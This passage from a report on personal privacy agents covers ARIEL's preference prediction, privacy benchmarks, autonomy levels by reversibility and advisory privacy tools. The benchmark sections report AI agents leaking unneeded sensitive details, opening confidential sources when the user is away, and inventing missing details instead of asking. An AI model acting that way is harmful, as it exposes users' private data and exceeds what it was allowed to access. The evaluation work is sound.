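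The rule is logical, but it works on lists that are a language model's guesses, and these can be coarse. One list that Gemini 2.5 Pro made for a survey participant had six levels, the fifth of which was "Sensitive personal and location information". The full and partial numbers would probably both fall in that level, and the rule treats values on the same level as equally risky. If so, ARIEL could release the full number because the user had once approved sharing the partial one. Anyone installing such a system should read the lists before relying on the rule.

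#### What the 40.6% means

Flemings and colleagues tested ARIEL on answers from two older surveys, one about smart-home voice assistants and one about students' data. They took 500 people from the first and 302 from the second, stored 60 decisions per person and held back 10 to predict. They ran ARIEL on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the small open model Gemma 3 4B. For comparison, they showed the same models the same past decisions and asked directly for a verdict, allowing "undetermined" as an answer.

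Their main measure is the F1 score for approvals. It combines precision *P*, the share of the agent's approvals that the user would also have given, with recall *R*, the share of the user's approvals that the agent also gave:

*F1* = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

With GPT-5 on the student data, simple prompting scored 74.4 out of 100 and ARIEL scored 84.8. The paper reports this as a 40.6% reduction in error, because the gap to a perfect score fell from 25.6 to 15.2 points.

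However, the two methods answered different sets of requests. Simple prompting gave a verdict on 2,961 of the 3,020 requests, while ARIEL gave one on only 1,603 and escalated the other 47%. Flemings and colleagues also report results for prompting without the "undetermined" option on just those 1,603 requests, where GPT-5 scored 82.0. When both methods are compared on the same requests, ARIEL's advantage is 2.8 points with GPT-5 and 0.2 points with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the smart-home data.

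ARIEL's main strength is choosing which requests to escalate to the user. GPT-5 scored only 65.3 when prompted to decide the student requests that ARIEL had declined to judge. The user still has to answer the escalated requests, which made up 24% to 26% of the smart-home data and 44% to 47% of the student data, depending on the model.

With 20 past decisions instead of 60, ARIEL's F1 score for approvals on the smart-home data fell by 3.4%, compared with 8.8% for prompting. But ARIEL found far fewer past decisions that settled a new request, so it kept its accuracy partly by asking more often. Flemings and colleagues did not test users with no history.

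Peter could trace each ARIEL verdict to the old decision behind it. Asking a language model to explain itself is a poor substitute, because the models' predictions got worse when they had to write out their reasoning before judging from past decisions.

ARIEL assumes that requests are honest. If a fraudster poses as the bank, ARIEL will apply the rule correctly to false information, so another part of the system has to check who is asking.

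### Earlier assistants that handed decisions back

The idea of returning doubtful cases to the user predates these models. *Uncertainty-aware Personal Assistant for Making Personalized Privacy Decisions* (Aycı, Sensoy and colleagues, 2022) describes PURE, an assistant that labels a picture private or public when its user is about to share it. PURE uses evidential deep learning, which gives a measure of uncertainty with each label. If the uncertainty is high, PURE makes no recommendation and leaves the choice to the user. It also considers pictures the user has already labelled and whether that user would mind more if a private picture were labelled public or a public one private.

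Kökciyan and Yolum's PAS assistant, also from 2022, did something similar for privacy decisions in different situations and passed ambiguous ones to a person. Flemings and colleagues cite it among the predecessors of their work.

PURE and ARIEL can treat different cases as doubtful. A beach photograph may be easy to classify as public, so PURE would have no reason to prompt Peter about it, but ARIEL would prompt him if he has never made a decision about a similar picture.

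Escalating uncertain decisions to the user works only if the measure of uncertainty is informative. Groschupp and colleagues compared models' confidence in a decision with the share of people who had made the same decision. GPT-4o tended to be more confident when more people agreed with it (a correlation of 0.51), but the newer GPT-4.1's confidence was unrelated to agreement (−0.02). A developer who switches models therefore has to check again whether confidence is informative.

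### What recent models score

Most benchmarks of agents' privacy judgement test shared norms. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a large recent one, with 936 office and personal tasks in 11 simulated applications such as Gmail, Slack and WhatsApp. In one task, a recruiter asks the agent to send the hiring manager an update on a job candidate. An agent running on GPT-6 Astra found the candidate's background check and included it in the update, though the task didn't require it.

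| Model and the software running it | Tasks completed | Tasks with a leak, one run | Tasks with a leak in any of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI Agents SDK | 96.9% | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google ADK | 95.4% | 79.3% | 96.4% |
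| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google ADK | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

Guo and colleagues worded the tasks to tempt an agent into saying too much, then kept only those on which another agent had already leaked something, so these rates don't show how often agents leak in everyday use. The differences between agents are more informative. All of them completed nearly every task, so an agent's competence at the job is a poor guide to its discretion. The surrounding software changed Claude Opus 5's result by 11 points, so a score for a model alone doesn't apply to a product built on it.

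The agents were better at protecting information that looks secret. On average, they leaked 17.1% of protected credit-card details and 29.4% of Social Security numbers, but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. This is a problem for Peter because his old posts are full of details about his holidays and habits, which are similar to the kinds of information the agents leaked most.

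Guo and colleagues had a language model play a strict, a pragmatic and an unconcerned person, and protected an item only if all three objected to its disclosure. This removes the cases on which real people differ, so a perfect score on their test would not show that an agent can predict a particular user's privacy decisions.

*PrivacySkills*, a benchmark by Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues (2026), measures what an agent reads rather than what it reveals. Each task required one fact, which the agent could get by asking the user, checking a public source or opening a confidential one such as a mailbox. Five open-weight models opened the confidential source in 30% of valid runs, and in 45% when they were told the user couldn't respond. So an agent that is supposed to ask its user may search private records when the user is away, even if a public page has the answer.

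Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) report the closest test for individual preferences in *CIDER*. They showed 169 people situations in which someone passes on sensitive information, each worded nine ways, from vague and anonymous to detailed and fully identifying. Participants accepted about half of the versions overall, but the share fell from 73.8% for the vaguest, anonymous versions to 29.2% for the most detailed, identifying ones.

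With a full history of six past situations, GPT-5.4 was the most accurate of the 12 models. It correctly predicted 72.5% of a person's answers, compared with 61.9% without the history. Each situation came with nine answers, so the model had 54 decisions to learn from. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 72.0% with the history and was the only model for which the history reduced both kinds of error for every type of wording.

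GPT-5.4 sometimes made wrong predictions because it relied on general norms. In one situation, a coach tells a close friend about an athlete's medical problem. GPT-5.4 predicted that the participant would reject all nine versions because a coach has a duty of confidentiality, but the participant had accepted all nine. It made the opposite error in a situation where a man describes his own finances. It predicted that the participant would accept every version because people are comfortable sharing their own information, but the participant had rejected them all.

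### Running the test

A developer can test an agent on any set of decisions the user has already made. The developer shows the agent some of them, asks it to predict the rest, and compares its predictions with the user's actual decisions. Related decisions should all go in the same group, either shown or predicted. If the agent has seen Peter's decisions about 19 photographs from one holiday, correctly predicting the 20th is weak evidence that it can predict his other decisions. The developer should also save the newest decisions for the agent to predict, since its job will be to predict future ones. The surveys behind ARIEL's results did not track changes over time, so they could not test how well it predicts later decisions from earlier ones.

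The result should not be a single accuracy figure. Suppose Peter would approve 900 of 1,000 held-back requests and refuse 100, and three imaginary agents do as follows:

| Agent | Wrongful sharing | Wrongful refusal | Escalated | Accuracy on the requests it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 0% | 90% |
| B | 10 | 90 | 0% | 90% |
| C | 5 | 25 | 40% | 95% |

Agents A and B are equally accurate, but A approved every request and caused ten times as many unwanted disclosures as B. Agent C has the highest accuracy, 95%, but it left 400 decisions to Peter and may have scored higher only because the requests it answered were easier. To check this, the developer has to score B on the same 600 requests that C answered.

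The same problem appears in real results. The 85.1% accuracy in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* works out to about 352 wrongful grants and 776 wrongful refusals. The grants are fewer, but they make up 15.2% of what users wanted to refuse. In Groschupp and colleagues' experiment, the written statements improved GPT-4o's accuracy by only four points, but this small gain hides a large improvement in safety. Wrongful sharing fell by more than a third, from 16.4% to 10.4% of all decisions, while wrongful refusal rose from 17.2% to 19.2%.

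Accuracy should also be reported with the escalation rate, the share of requests the system passes to the user. When the permission system answered only the requests it was most confident about, its accuracy rose from 85.1% to 94.4%, but it answered just 25.9% of them. At 100 requests a day, it would make one or two mistakes instead of 15 and leave the user with 74 questions. Collaborative filtering alone did slightly better under this rule, with 95.8% accuracy on 27.3% of requests, though it was less accurate when it had to answer every request. Developers should therefore compare systems at the escalation rate they intend to use.

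The choice of decisions to test also matters. The permission experiment tested predictions only for "always share" and "never share" answers. Participants gave one of those two firm answers to fewer than half of the requests for data the agent needed. The experiment excluded "yes, but ask me next time" and "no, but ask me next time", so it left out the cases in which people had said they wanted to be consulted. Flemings and colleagues similarly removed neutral answers from the smart-home survey.

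Averages hide differences between users. The permission system made no mistakes for 12.7% of people, but for one person it was right only 49% of the time. Peter needs to know how well the agent predicts his own decisions. He should also have it repeat the test several times, because Guo and colleagues found with *AgentCIScope* that a second run can leak information the first did not.

### What breaks prediction

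Past decisions predict new ones poorly when a user's preferences change. An agent that learned from Peter's teenage posts would infer that he likes to share everything. It should learn instead from his current decisions about those posts. His preferences may change again, though, and ARIEL cannot detect that. Flemings and colleagues suggest that the agent could occasionally ask the user about requests it would otherwise decide alone.

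People also contradict themselves. One smart-home participant refused to let a finance app have bank details for making transactions but accepted the same request when it included no purpose. Flemings and colleagues examined 20 ARIEL errors and found that five came from contradictions like this. Ten came from badly ordered lists, often because a recipient such as "housemates" appeared only once or twice in the history, and five came from putting a value at the wrong level.

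Some of users' past decisions are mistakes. When participants in the permission experiment wrongly believed that an agent needed some piece of data, they shared it about 78% of the time. An agent that predicted them perfectly would overshare as they did. Groschupp and colleagues showed users 611 decisions on which GPT-4o had disagreed with them, together with its reasons, and users accepted the model's choice in 48.6% of cases. They accepted it much more often when the model had been stricter than they were (59.8%) than when it had allowed something they had refused (27.3%). A mismatch with the user's first answer therefore isn't always an error, although some users may have been persuaded by a fluent explanation rather than by a better decision.

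New kinds of request are hard to predict because there are few similar past decisions to compare them with. The person whose decisions the permission system predicted with 49% accuracy shared data freely for smart-home, travel and health tasks but tended to refuse for social, financial and shopping tasks, so decisions about one group misled the system about the other. ARIEL's limit of one differing parameter makes it escalate many unfamiliar requests to the user. This is safer, but people who are new to the system or start using a new service get the most questions.

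Better prediction also requires a detailed and sensitive record of what a person wants to hide. Guo and colleagues point out that the models that best used the *CIDER* histories usually run on a company's servers. Models small enough for a user's own device did worse, and Llama 3.1 8B never reached 60% accuracy. A history can reveal less and still be useful. GPT-5.4 predicted 68.7% of answers when the history showed only how detailed and identifying each version was, without describing the situation. ARIEL's strict rules also helped the small Gemma model, raising its F1 score for approvals on the student data from 63.4 to 80.4. However, Gemma escalated 46% of the requests, so a user who wanted to keep the record on their own device would have to answer more questions.

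## Choosing which decisions the agent makes, asks about or leaves alone

Suppose an agent estimates a 5% chance that Peter would object to its next action. If the action is to hide a holiday photograph, the agent can go ahead, because he can make the picture visible again. If the action is to email a medical letter to his employer, a 5% chance is far too high. A single degree of autonomy for the whole agent would be wrong for one of these actions, even though the prediction is equally good for both. Whoever sets the degree should therefore choose it separately for each kind of action.

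Some agents already divide decisions this way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses websites, asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), a system for agents that work alongside a person, the developer labels each type of action. Uploading a file is "always irreversible", so the user has to approve it, while scrolling is "never irreversible" and goes ahead without approval. Clicking a button is "maybe irreversible" because it could open a menu or publish a post, so a language model decides whether to ask the user.

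The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also judged permission requests by their risk and context. But an agent can follow such distinctions only if someone has defined them. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) argues that deletion, permission changes and outgoing messages can each have a different kind of oversight, as long as the designer explicitly assigns one to every action.

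### Listing the actions and splitting them into stages

The list should include everything the agent could do with its tools and accounts, not only what its user expects. "Manage my old posts" is too broad to be an entry because it covers several actions, such as reading a post, changing its audience, deleting it, removing a tag and messaging a friend about it. Each action needs its own entry, and a separate one for each platform if the platforms handle it differently.

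Each action also has stages. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision. A designer can automate each stage to a different extent. Peter's agent gathers information when it reads his posts, analyses it when it identifies a post that shows his street, decides when it chooses to hide that post, and carries out the decision when it changes the setting.

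A tool that only advises, such as the Summary Bot, can therefore be highly automated in the early stages. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in agents that work with data, points out that information can leak through an agent's searches, stored notes and messages to other agents, well before any final action. If Peter's agent types his full address into a search engine to find out whether a photograph shows his house, it has already disclosed the address by the time it asks him whether to hide the photograph.

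*Designing for Doubt* (2026) describes how an unverified assumption early in a task becomes the basis for later steps. For example, the agent might mistake a friend's flat for Peter's old home and propose to hide 40 pictures of it. Peter may approve all 40 without noticing the error. Asking him "Is this where you used to live?" during the analysis would be better, and would take one question instead of 40.

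The next step is to rate each action in four respects:

- Sensitivity depends on what the data reveals and about whom.
- The size of the harm also depends on who receives the data.
- Reversibility is how far the user can get back to the earlier situation, and at what cost.
- Frequency determines how many questions the user would face, and how often the agent would repeat a mistake.

### What can be undone

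*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for calling an action fully restorable. There must be a complete record of the earlier state. The user must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Hiding a post can meet these conditions if the agent first records who could see it. Deletion often fails the first condition, because a saved copy can restore a picture but usually not its comments or original date. Removing Peter's tag from a friend's photograph may fail the second, because restoring it might require the friend to tag him again. Disclosure fails the third as soon as someone reads the message, because deleting it doesn't remove what the reader remembers or has copied. Similarly, hiding an old post stops new people from seeing it but doesn't remove what earlier viewers remember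 or have copied.

Hiding a post and unhiding it are very different actions, even if the platform uses the same switch for both. Unhiding a post discloses it, so an agent with permission to hide posts by itself shouldn't automatically have permission to unhide them.

Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes and suggest how much autonomy an agent should have in each. The last column of the table applies the classes to Peter.

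| Class | Can the user get back to the earlier state? | Suggested autonomy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing has changed | Act | Check who can see a post |
| Restorable | Yes, exactly | Act, then notify the user | Hide a post after recording its audience |
| Compensable | Nearly, at a known and limited cost | Ask, or stay within a budget the user has approved | Delete a post whose picture Peter could upload again |
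| Hard to recover | Only with outside help or unlimited effort | Ask each time | Remove a tag that only a friend can restore |
| Irreversible | No | Never act alone | Send a photograph to someone |

The classes are less clear-cut than they look in the table. The "hard to recover" class also includes changes to access, so a strict reader could put hiding a post there and have the agent ask each time. When Sufi reviewed 148 tools with the help of AI, only 75 of the ratings matched the project's draft labels. Another 67 were stricter, partly because of different assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. Developers can't simply rely on the hints that tools supply about themselves either. For 61 of 481 tools, using these hints instead of the draft labels changed whether the agent would ask for approval.

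The same command can also have different results in different programs. Waghmare and Sufi typed text into a simple form, closed the browser tab and reopened it. The text came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. In another experiment, they let an agent edit a file, made a later edit themselves and then restored a saved copy of the whole file. This erased the later edit every time. An agent that restored all of Peter's old audience settings could similarly overwrite choices he had made since, so it should restore the settings only for the posts he asks about.

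*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends judging an action's reversibility by whether its consequences can be undone, rather than by whether an undo command exists, and reviewing an action more thoroughly beforehand if its consequences are hard to repair. The procedure also rates sensitivity and harm, because reversibility isn't enough by itself. For example, an agent that books a restaurant for Peter can't take back the disclosure that he wants a table for two, but he hardly needs to approve that disclosure separately.

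### Who sets the limits

Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, propose that the user decide which actions an agent may take alone. By default, the agent may not start any task for the user. The user can then sort tasks into tiers, for example by the sensitivity of the data, the size of the consequences or whether they can be reversed, and let the agent act alone in some of them. If the user isn't there to answer, the agent saves the decision for them or declines the task. The agent also has no power to express preferences on the user's behalf.

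One prototype books a weekend trip. It searches for flights, holds a hotel room, buys a non-refundable ticket and sends passport details to the airline. The platform also starts tracking fares and signs the user up for a newsletter. When the platform treated its default tiers as the user's consent, four of these six actions ran without approval. When the user's own preferences applied, the agent had to ask about every action the user hadn't explicitly allowed.

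Kochar and colleagues also checked the documentation of 30 AI products from 18 companies in October 2026. The table gives the results for controls that affect what an agent may do alone. The totals differ because some controls don't apply to every product.

| Documented control | Products that offer it |
|---|---|
| Limit which apps, sites, files and networks the agent can reach | 21 of 28 |
| Require approval before agent actions | 19 of 28 |
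| Pause or delete scheduled and background tasks | 14 of 25 |
| Revoke the agent's access and clear its working state | 11 of 28 |
| Stop proactive suggestions and background AI | 8 of 24 |

Only the second row belongs to the audit's autonomy category. About two thirds of the products offered some form of approval, but a product needed only one documented setting to count, so the figure doesn't show how many let users choose separately for sending, hiding and deleting. The audit covered what companies wrote about their controls and didn't test whether the controls worked.

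The default matters too, especially for people who never open the settings. Only 40% of the settings and actions in the audit had a documented default. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, starts interactive sessions in a mode where a classifier, instead of the user, approves actions. Kochar and colleagues mention this mode as an example of a weaker control than the one they propose.

#### Inferred preferences

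Kochar and colleagues' ban on expressing preferences seems to conflict with many designs for privacy agents. The ARIEL system infers new decisions from its user's past ones. Xu and Li's Simulated Privacy Community goes further and would apply preferences simulated from other people. Kochar and colleagues state the ban in a single sentence and don't discuss how it would apply to such systems.

A narrow reading still allows prediction. If Peter lets his agent hide old posts, it can predict which ones he would want hidden. It is not allowed to infer from his carelessness as a teenager that he is happy for a platform to train AI on his photographs, and then tell the platform that he agrees. A harder case is an agent that stops asking about deletions because Peter approved the last 50. The agent would then be changing the limits he set, and under Kochar and colleagues' approach, that should be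 his decision.

Their caution is reasonable, since a company may profit from overestimating what its users accept. But an agent that asks about everything its user hasn't mentioned may ask very often, and Kochar and colleagues themselves warn against repeating the excess of cookie banners. Declining can also be risky. It keeps passport details from an airline, but it leaves Peter's address on a public page while he is away.

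One compromise is to let the agent infer stricter limits but not looser ones. If Peter keeps refusing to share anything about his health, the agent can start withholding that information without asking. If he keeps approving deletions, it can suggest that he change the setting, but it has to ask before each deletion until he does.

### When to ask

Even with permission to act alone, an agent will meet cases where it should ask or do nothing. A simple calculation can help it choose. Let

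- *p* be the chance that the user would object to the action,
- *L* the loss from an unwanted action,
- *B* the loss from withholding a wanted action,
- *a* the cost of asking a question, and
- *r* the catch rate, the share of unwanted actions that the user notices and stops when asked.

The expected costs are:

- acting: *pL*
- refusing: (1 − *p*)*B*
- asking: *a* + *p*(1 − *r*)*L*

Asking always costs the user some time, and some unwanted actions still get through. Comparing the costs shows when asking is the cheapest option. It beats acting if *prL* > *a*, which means

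*p* > *a* / (*rL*).

It beats refusing if *a* + *p*(1 − *r*)*L* < (1 − *p*)*B*, which means

*p* < (*B* − *a*) / (*B* + (1 − *r*)*L*).

Suppose a question costs 1 unit, an unwanted disclosure costs 100 and withholding a wanted one costs 10. The best choice then depends on how carefully the user checks:

| User's catch rate | Act if *p* is | Ask if *p* is | Refuse if *p* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | below 1% | 1% to 90% | above 90% |
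| 68% | below about 1.5% | about 1.5% to 21% | above about 21% |
| User unavailable | below about 9% | – | above about 9% |

If the user catches every unwanted disclosure, asking is the best choice in almost every case. But if the user misses about a third of them, the agent should refuse in many cases where it would otherwise have asked. At *p* = 50%, the expected loss is 1 for asking a user who catches everything and 5 for refusing. If the user catches only 68%, the expected loss from asking rises to 1 + 0.5 × 0.32 × 100 = 17, while that from refusing stays at 5. "If in doubt, ask" is therefore good advice only when the doubt is mild.

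The two limits meet when the user's catch rate *r* equals *a*/*L* + *a*/*B*, which is 11% in this example. Below that rate, asking is never the best choice, so the agent should only choose between acting and refusing.

The results are very different for an action that is easy to undo. Suppose that hiding a post Peter wanted to keep public does only 2 units of harm, because he can restore it, while leaving an embarrassing post public does 10. At a catch rate of 68%, the agent should hide the post without asking if the chance that he would object is below about 74%, ask if it is between 74% and 85%, and leave the post alone if it is higher.

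#### Where the calculation comes from

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied this kind of reasoning to LookOut, an assistant for the email and calendar program Outlook. In a mixed-initiative system, either the person or the software can take the next step. LookOut read each message the user opened and used a classifier trained on about 1,000 messages to estimate the chance that the user wanted to schedule something.

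Horvitz assigned values to acting and not acting, both when the user wanted the service and when they didn't. He weighted these values by the estimated probability that the user wanted it, which gave the expected value of each choice. The threshold for acting was the probability at which the two expected values were equal. Adding a third choice, asking the user, produced two thresholds. LookOut did nothing below the lower threshold, asked between the two, and opened the calendar above the higher one. This order is the reverse of the one in the table because Horvitz's probability is the chance that the user wants the action.

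Users of LookOut could enter their own values for the outcomes or set the two thresholds directly. LookOut inferred from an email what the user wanted, but the user decided how certain that inference had to be. A privacy agent could combine inference with the user's own limits in the same way. Its mistakes, however, can be far more serious than opening an unwanted calendar window, which was usually the worst LookOut did.

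The user's catch rate matters when deciding whether the agent should ask. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that a system should hand over a case when its own expected loss is greater than the other decision-maker's expected loss plus the loss from asking. These aren't necessarily the cases in which the system is most uncertain. If Peter can't remember who was in an old group chat, he may be no better than the agent at judging whether a post from it is safe.

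Later systems calculate the benefit of a question in more detail. The method in *Value of Information* (2026) estimates how much an answer would improve the result, and the agent asks only if the improvement is worth the user's time and effort. REVOIR, the assistant in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), also accounts for whether the user could correct the action afterwards, in which case it may be better to act first.

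Without such a rule, a language model may ask too little. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites a benchmark on which ten models asked too few clarifying questions, and the problem grew worse as conversations went on. In another test it cites, agents tended to invent missing details rather than ask for them. A privacy agent might invent the recipient in this way.

#### Inputs that are hard to measure

None of the five inputs is easy to obtain. The agent can estimate *p* from past decisions, but tests have revealed weaknesses in such predictions. *L* may depend on who finds a post ten years from now. *B* is hard to observe because people may never learn what an agent withheld.

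The designer doesn't need to express these losses in money, because only their ratios matter, such as how many times worse an unwanted disclosure is than an interruption. Changing a ratio can move the thresholds a lot. If *L* rises from 100 to 1,000 and the catch rate stays at 68%, the range for asking shrinks to between about 0.15% and 2.7%, and the agent should refuse everything above that. Since nobody can say exactly how bad a future disclosure would be, it is worth trying several values. If they all lead to the same choice, the uncertainty doesn't matter much.

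The values of *a* and *r* also depend on how many questions the agent asks. The hundredth question of the day is more annoying than the first, and a tired user is more likely to approve it without reading it. A catch rate measured at five questions a day may not hold at 100.

The calculation also leaves out the possibility that users reject things they want. *CAPTURE* (2026), a study of how agents can tell real changes in preference from planted ones, models a question as having a fixed cost and an answer equally likely to be wrong in either direction. Under that model, a user in the disclosure example with a 68% catch rate would also wrongly reject 32% of wanted disclosures. This adds 0.32(1 − *p*)*B* to the cost of asking and shrinks the range in which asking is best from 1.5%–21% to about 6%–15%.

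### Peter's 2,000 old posts

Suppose Peter has 2,000 old posts on three platforms. A photo app lets him hide individual posts. A forum only lets him delete them permanently. A microblog moves deleted posts to a bin, from which he can restore them for 30 days.

His agent finds 560 posts that reveal something he might now want to keep private, such as his address or his school, and 1,440 that seem harmless. Of the 560 posts, 300 are on the photo app, 120 on the forum and 140 on the microblog. These numbers are invented to illustrate how the procedure leads to different degrees of autonomy within one job.

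| Action | Posts | Worst likely mistake | Can Peter undo it? | Degree of autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read posts and their audience settings | 2,000 | The agent's provider stores or leaks them | No, once a copy has leaked | Fully autonomous, within the accounts Peter has connected |
| Read private messages for background | – | The agent learns friends' secrets | No | Not allowed |
| Sort posts by what they reveal | 2,000 | A revealing post passes as harmless | Yes, if he finds it | Fully autonomous; Peter checks 50 "harmless" posts |
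| Hide personal posts on the photo app | 260 | A post he likes disappears for a while | Yes | Fully autonomous, with a list afterwards |
| Hide photo app posts that people may still use | 40 | He misses enquiries about his work | Only partly | Half-autonomous: asks about each post |
| Delete forum posts he probably doesn't want | 90 | He loses a discussion he valued | No | Half-autonomous: saves a copy and asks about each post |
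| Delete forum posts he may well want to keep | 30 | The same | No | User-controlled: lists them and leaves them alone |
| Delete microblog posts | 140 | He notices a mistake after the 30 days | For 30 days | Half-autonomous: asks about ten similar posts at a time |
| Make any post visible to more people | – | The wrong person sees it | No | User-controlled: may suggest it |
| Accept new terms for the use of his data | – | A platform uses his posts in ways he dislikes | Often not | Not allowed; passes the request to Peter |

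Peter should approve this plan before the agent starts, so that the limits are his own. Giving the agent access to the accounts is a separate decision, even though reading them changes nothing on the platforms, and he may want to leave one account out.

The photo app appears twice because a mistake would do more harm with some posts than with others. Hiding an old party picture does little harm, but hiding the page through which people hire him could lose him work, and restoring the page wouldn't bring that work back. If that loss is 20 rather than 2 and the other values stay the same, the agent should ask whenever the chance that he would object is between about 7% and 55%.

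Some of the forum posts are above the limit for refusing and others are below it. Using the values from the disclosure example, the agent should leave a post alone if there is more than about a 21% chance that Peter would object to its deletion. It could delete the post without asking if the chance is below about 1.5%, but an agent can rarely be that sure, because even the most confident answers in the tests of privacy predictions were wrong about 4% to 6% of the time.

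On the microblog, the agent can put ten similar posts into one question. Peter will probably look at each post less carefully, but this matters less because he has 30 days to change his mind. If he takes 30 seconds for each group of ten and 15 seconds for every other decision, including the 50 posts he checks, the job takes about 52 minutes. Checking all 2,000 posts himself would take more than eight hours.

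Those 50 posts should be a random sample, because nobody else looks at the 1,440 posts that the agent considers harmless. If Peter finds no mistakes in the sample, up to about 6% of the 1,440, or some 85 posts, could still be revealing, at the usual 95% confidence level. He can check a larger sample if this seems too many.

The plan also has to change when the platforms change. If the forum introduced a way to hide posts, Peter would lose much less by not deleting one, because hiding it would keep most people from seeing it. If this lowered *B* from 10 to 2, asking about deletion would make sense only between about 1.5% and 3%. In nearly all cases, the agent should then hide the post and leave deletion to him.

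## User-controlled tools: the agent advises and the user acts

In the plan for Peter's 2,000 posts, the agent may suggest making a post visible to more people, but only Peter can do it. In a user-controlled tool, the same rule applies to every action, so the agent only makes suggestions and the user carries them out.

These tools give four main kinds of advice. Some explain a company's privacy policy by summarizing it or answering questions about it. Some periodically list what a person has shared or which apps have collected it. Others warn about sensitive details in a message before the person sends it. Still others recommend settings, such as which apps should have access to the phone's location.

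### A warning from start to finish

*Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026) tested a warning panel in a simulated version of ChatGPT. Suppose a student pastes the whole contract for a rented flat into the chat to ask who handles repairs. When the student clicks "send", the panel holds the message back. A detector in the browser searches the message for names, email addresses, phone numbers, physical addresses, dates of birth and Social Security numbers, and the panel lists the matches by type.

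The student can replace a detail with a label, swap it for a fake one or, for addresses and birth dates, keep only the general part, such as the state or the year. One button changes all details of a type in the same way, and another restores the originals. The panel also has shortcuts to ChatGPT's settings for memory and for the use of conversations in training. The message goes to the chatbot only when the student clicks to proceed, which they can do immediately without changing anything.

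Ten computer science students did tasks with invented data, first without the panel and then with it. They didn't know the study was about privacy. Without the panel, eight of them shared most of the sensitive details and showed no sign of considering whether they should. With the panel, three students anonymised every flagged detail, five anonymised some, and two sent flagged details unchanged.

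Every student used the panel in the second session, so practice could explain part of the change. But four students also began removing details by hand, and only after the panel had appeared at least once, which suggests that the panel prompted them.

### Recommended settings on people's own phones

Setting app permissions takes well over a hundred decisions, according to *It's Automatic* (Spice, 2016), an article from Carnegie Mellon University. Researchers there built an Android assistant to reduce that number. *Follow My Recommendations* (Liu, Andersen and colleagues, 2016) reports on its use by 72 people. *To Deny, or Not to Deny* (2016), an earlier draft with 51 participants, describes in detail how the assistant worked.

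The researchers collected permission settings from 84 people and sorted them into seven profiles. The assistant asked each new user up to five yes/no questions that mentioned apps on their phone, then assigned them a profile. It recommended permissions to deny, with a switch and an explanation for each, and the user could accept all, some or none. The assistant then made the accepted changes itself, so it is on the border between a tool that advises and a half-autonomous agent.

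Users adopted 78.7% of the recommendations. Over the following days, the assistant prompted them to review their settings, but they changed only 5.1% of the recommended settings they had adopted.

The draft compared 29 people who had the assistant with 22 who had only the permission manager and the daily prompts. On the first day, those with the assistant denied about seven permissions each, and the others between four and five. By the end, those with the assistant had changed an average of 8.6 settings and the others 6.7, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. The groups' comfort with their settings didn't differ significantly either.

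The high acceptance rate therefore doesn't prove that users ended up with better settings. The groups were too small to rule out a lasting benefit, but the clearest gain was convenience. One participant said a single click replaced 10 to 20.

### What explanations change

Language models can now explain privacy policies, which few people read. *Helping Johnny Make Sense of Privacy Policies with LLMs* (Freiberger, Fleig and Buchmann, 2025) presents PRISMe, a browser extension that assesses a website's policy while the user visits the site. It shows an overview first, then a more detailed dashboard, and has a chat for questions. The 22 people who tried it liked the clear overviews and being able to ask for more detail. The study examined how they understood and explored policies but didn't measure whether they acted differently outside the lab.

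*Smart Privacy Policy Assistant* (2026) comes closer to measuring an effect on decisions. Participants stated their privacy preferences and then made choices about services, with or without an assistant. Those with the assistant understood the policies better and were less likely to consent to practices that conflicted with their stated preferences. They took about as long as those without it. Comparing choices with stated preferences is a better measure than counting refused permissions, because someone who wants to share data shouldn't count as a failure.

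Other tools estimate how easily a stranger could identify the author of a post. *Supporting Informed Self-Disclosure* (Krsek, Ritter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a post that reveals only that its author is a woman in the United States, which could come from about 170 million people. If she adds that she plays tennis, the number falls to around 11 million, and each further detail reduces it.

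Krsek and colleagues asked 44 Reddit users to write endings for unfinished comics about people who receive such estimates. In 79 of the 132 stories, the character avoided being identified. Participants mostly imagined moderate edits that kept the point of the post, but some designs led them to imagine characters becoming anxious or censoring themselves needlessly. Designers can use these findings to anticipate such problems, though people may act differently when the post is their own.

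### Why leave the last step to the user?

A warning lets people consider something they would otherwise overlook. One student in Nezhad and colleagues' study saw dates of birth in the panel, went back to the contract and the task description, and concluded that the chatbot didn't need them. Others kept names because a summary of emails would have made little sense without them. The students knew what they wanted from the chatbot, and the detector didn't have that information.

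An agent's mistakes also do less damage when the user decides whether to act on its advice. If the panel wrongly flags a street name, the student loses a few seconds, but an agent that deletes posts by itself could destroy something valuable through the same error. And if the law requires a person's own deliberate act, as Morel and colleagues explain for consent under European data protection law, advice can help the person prepare for that act without replacing it.

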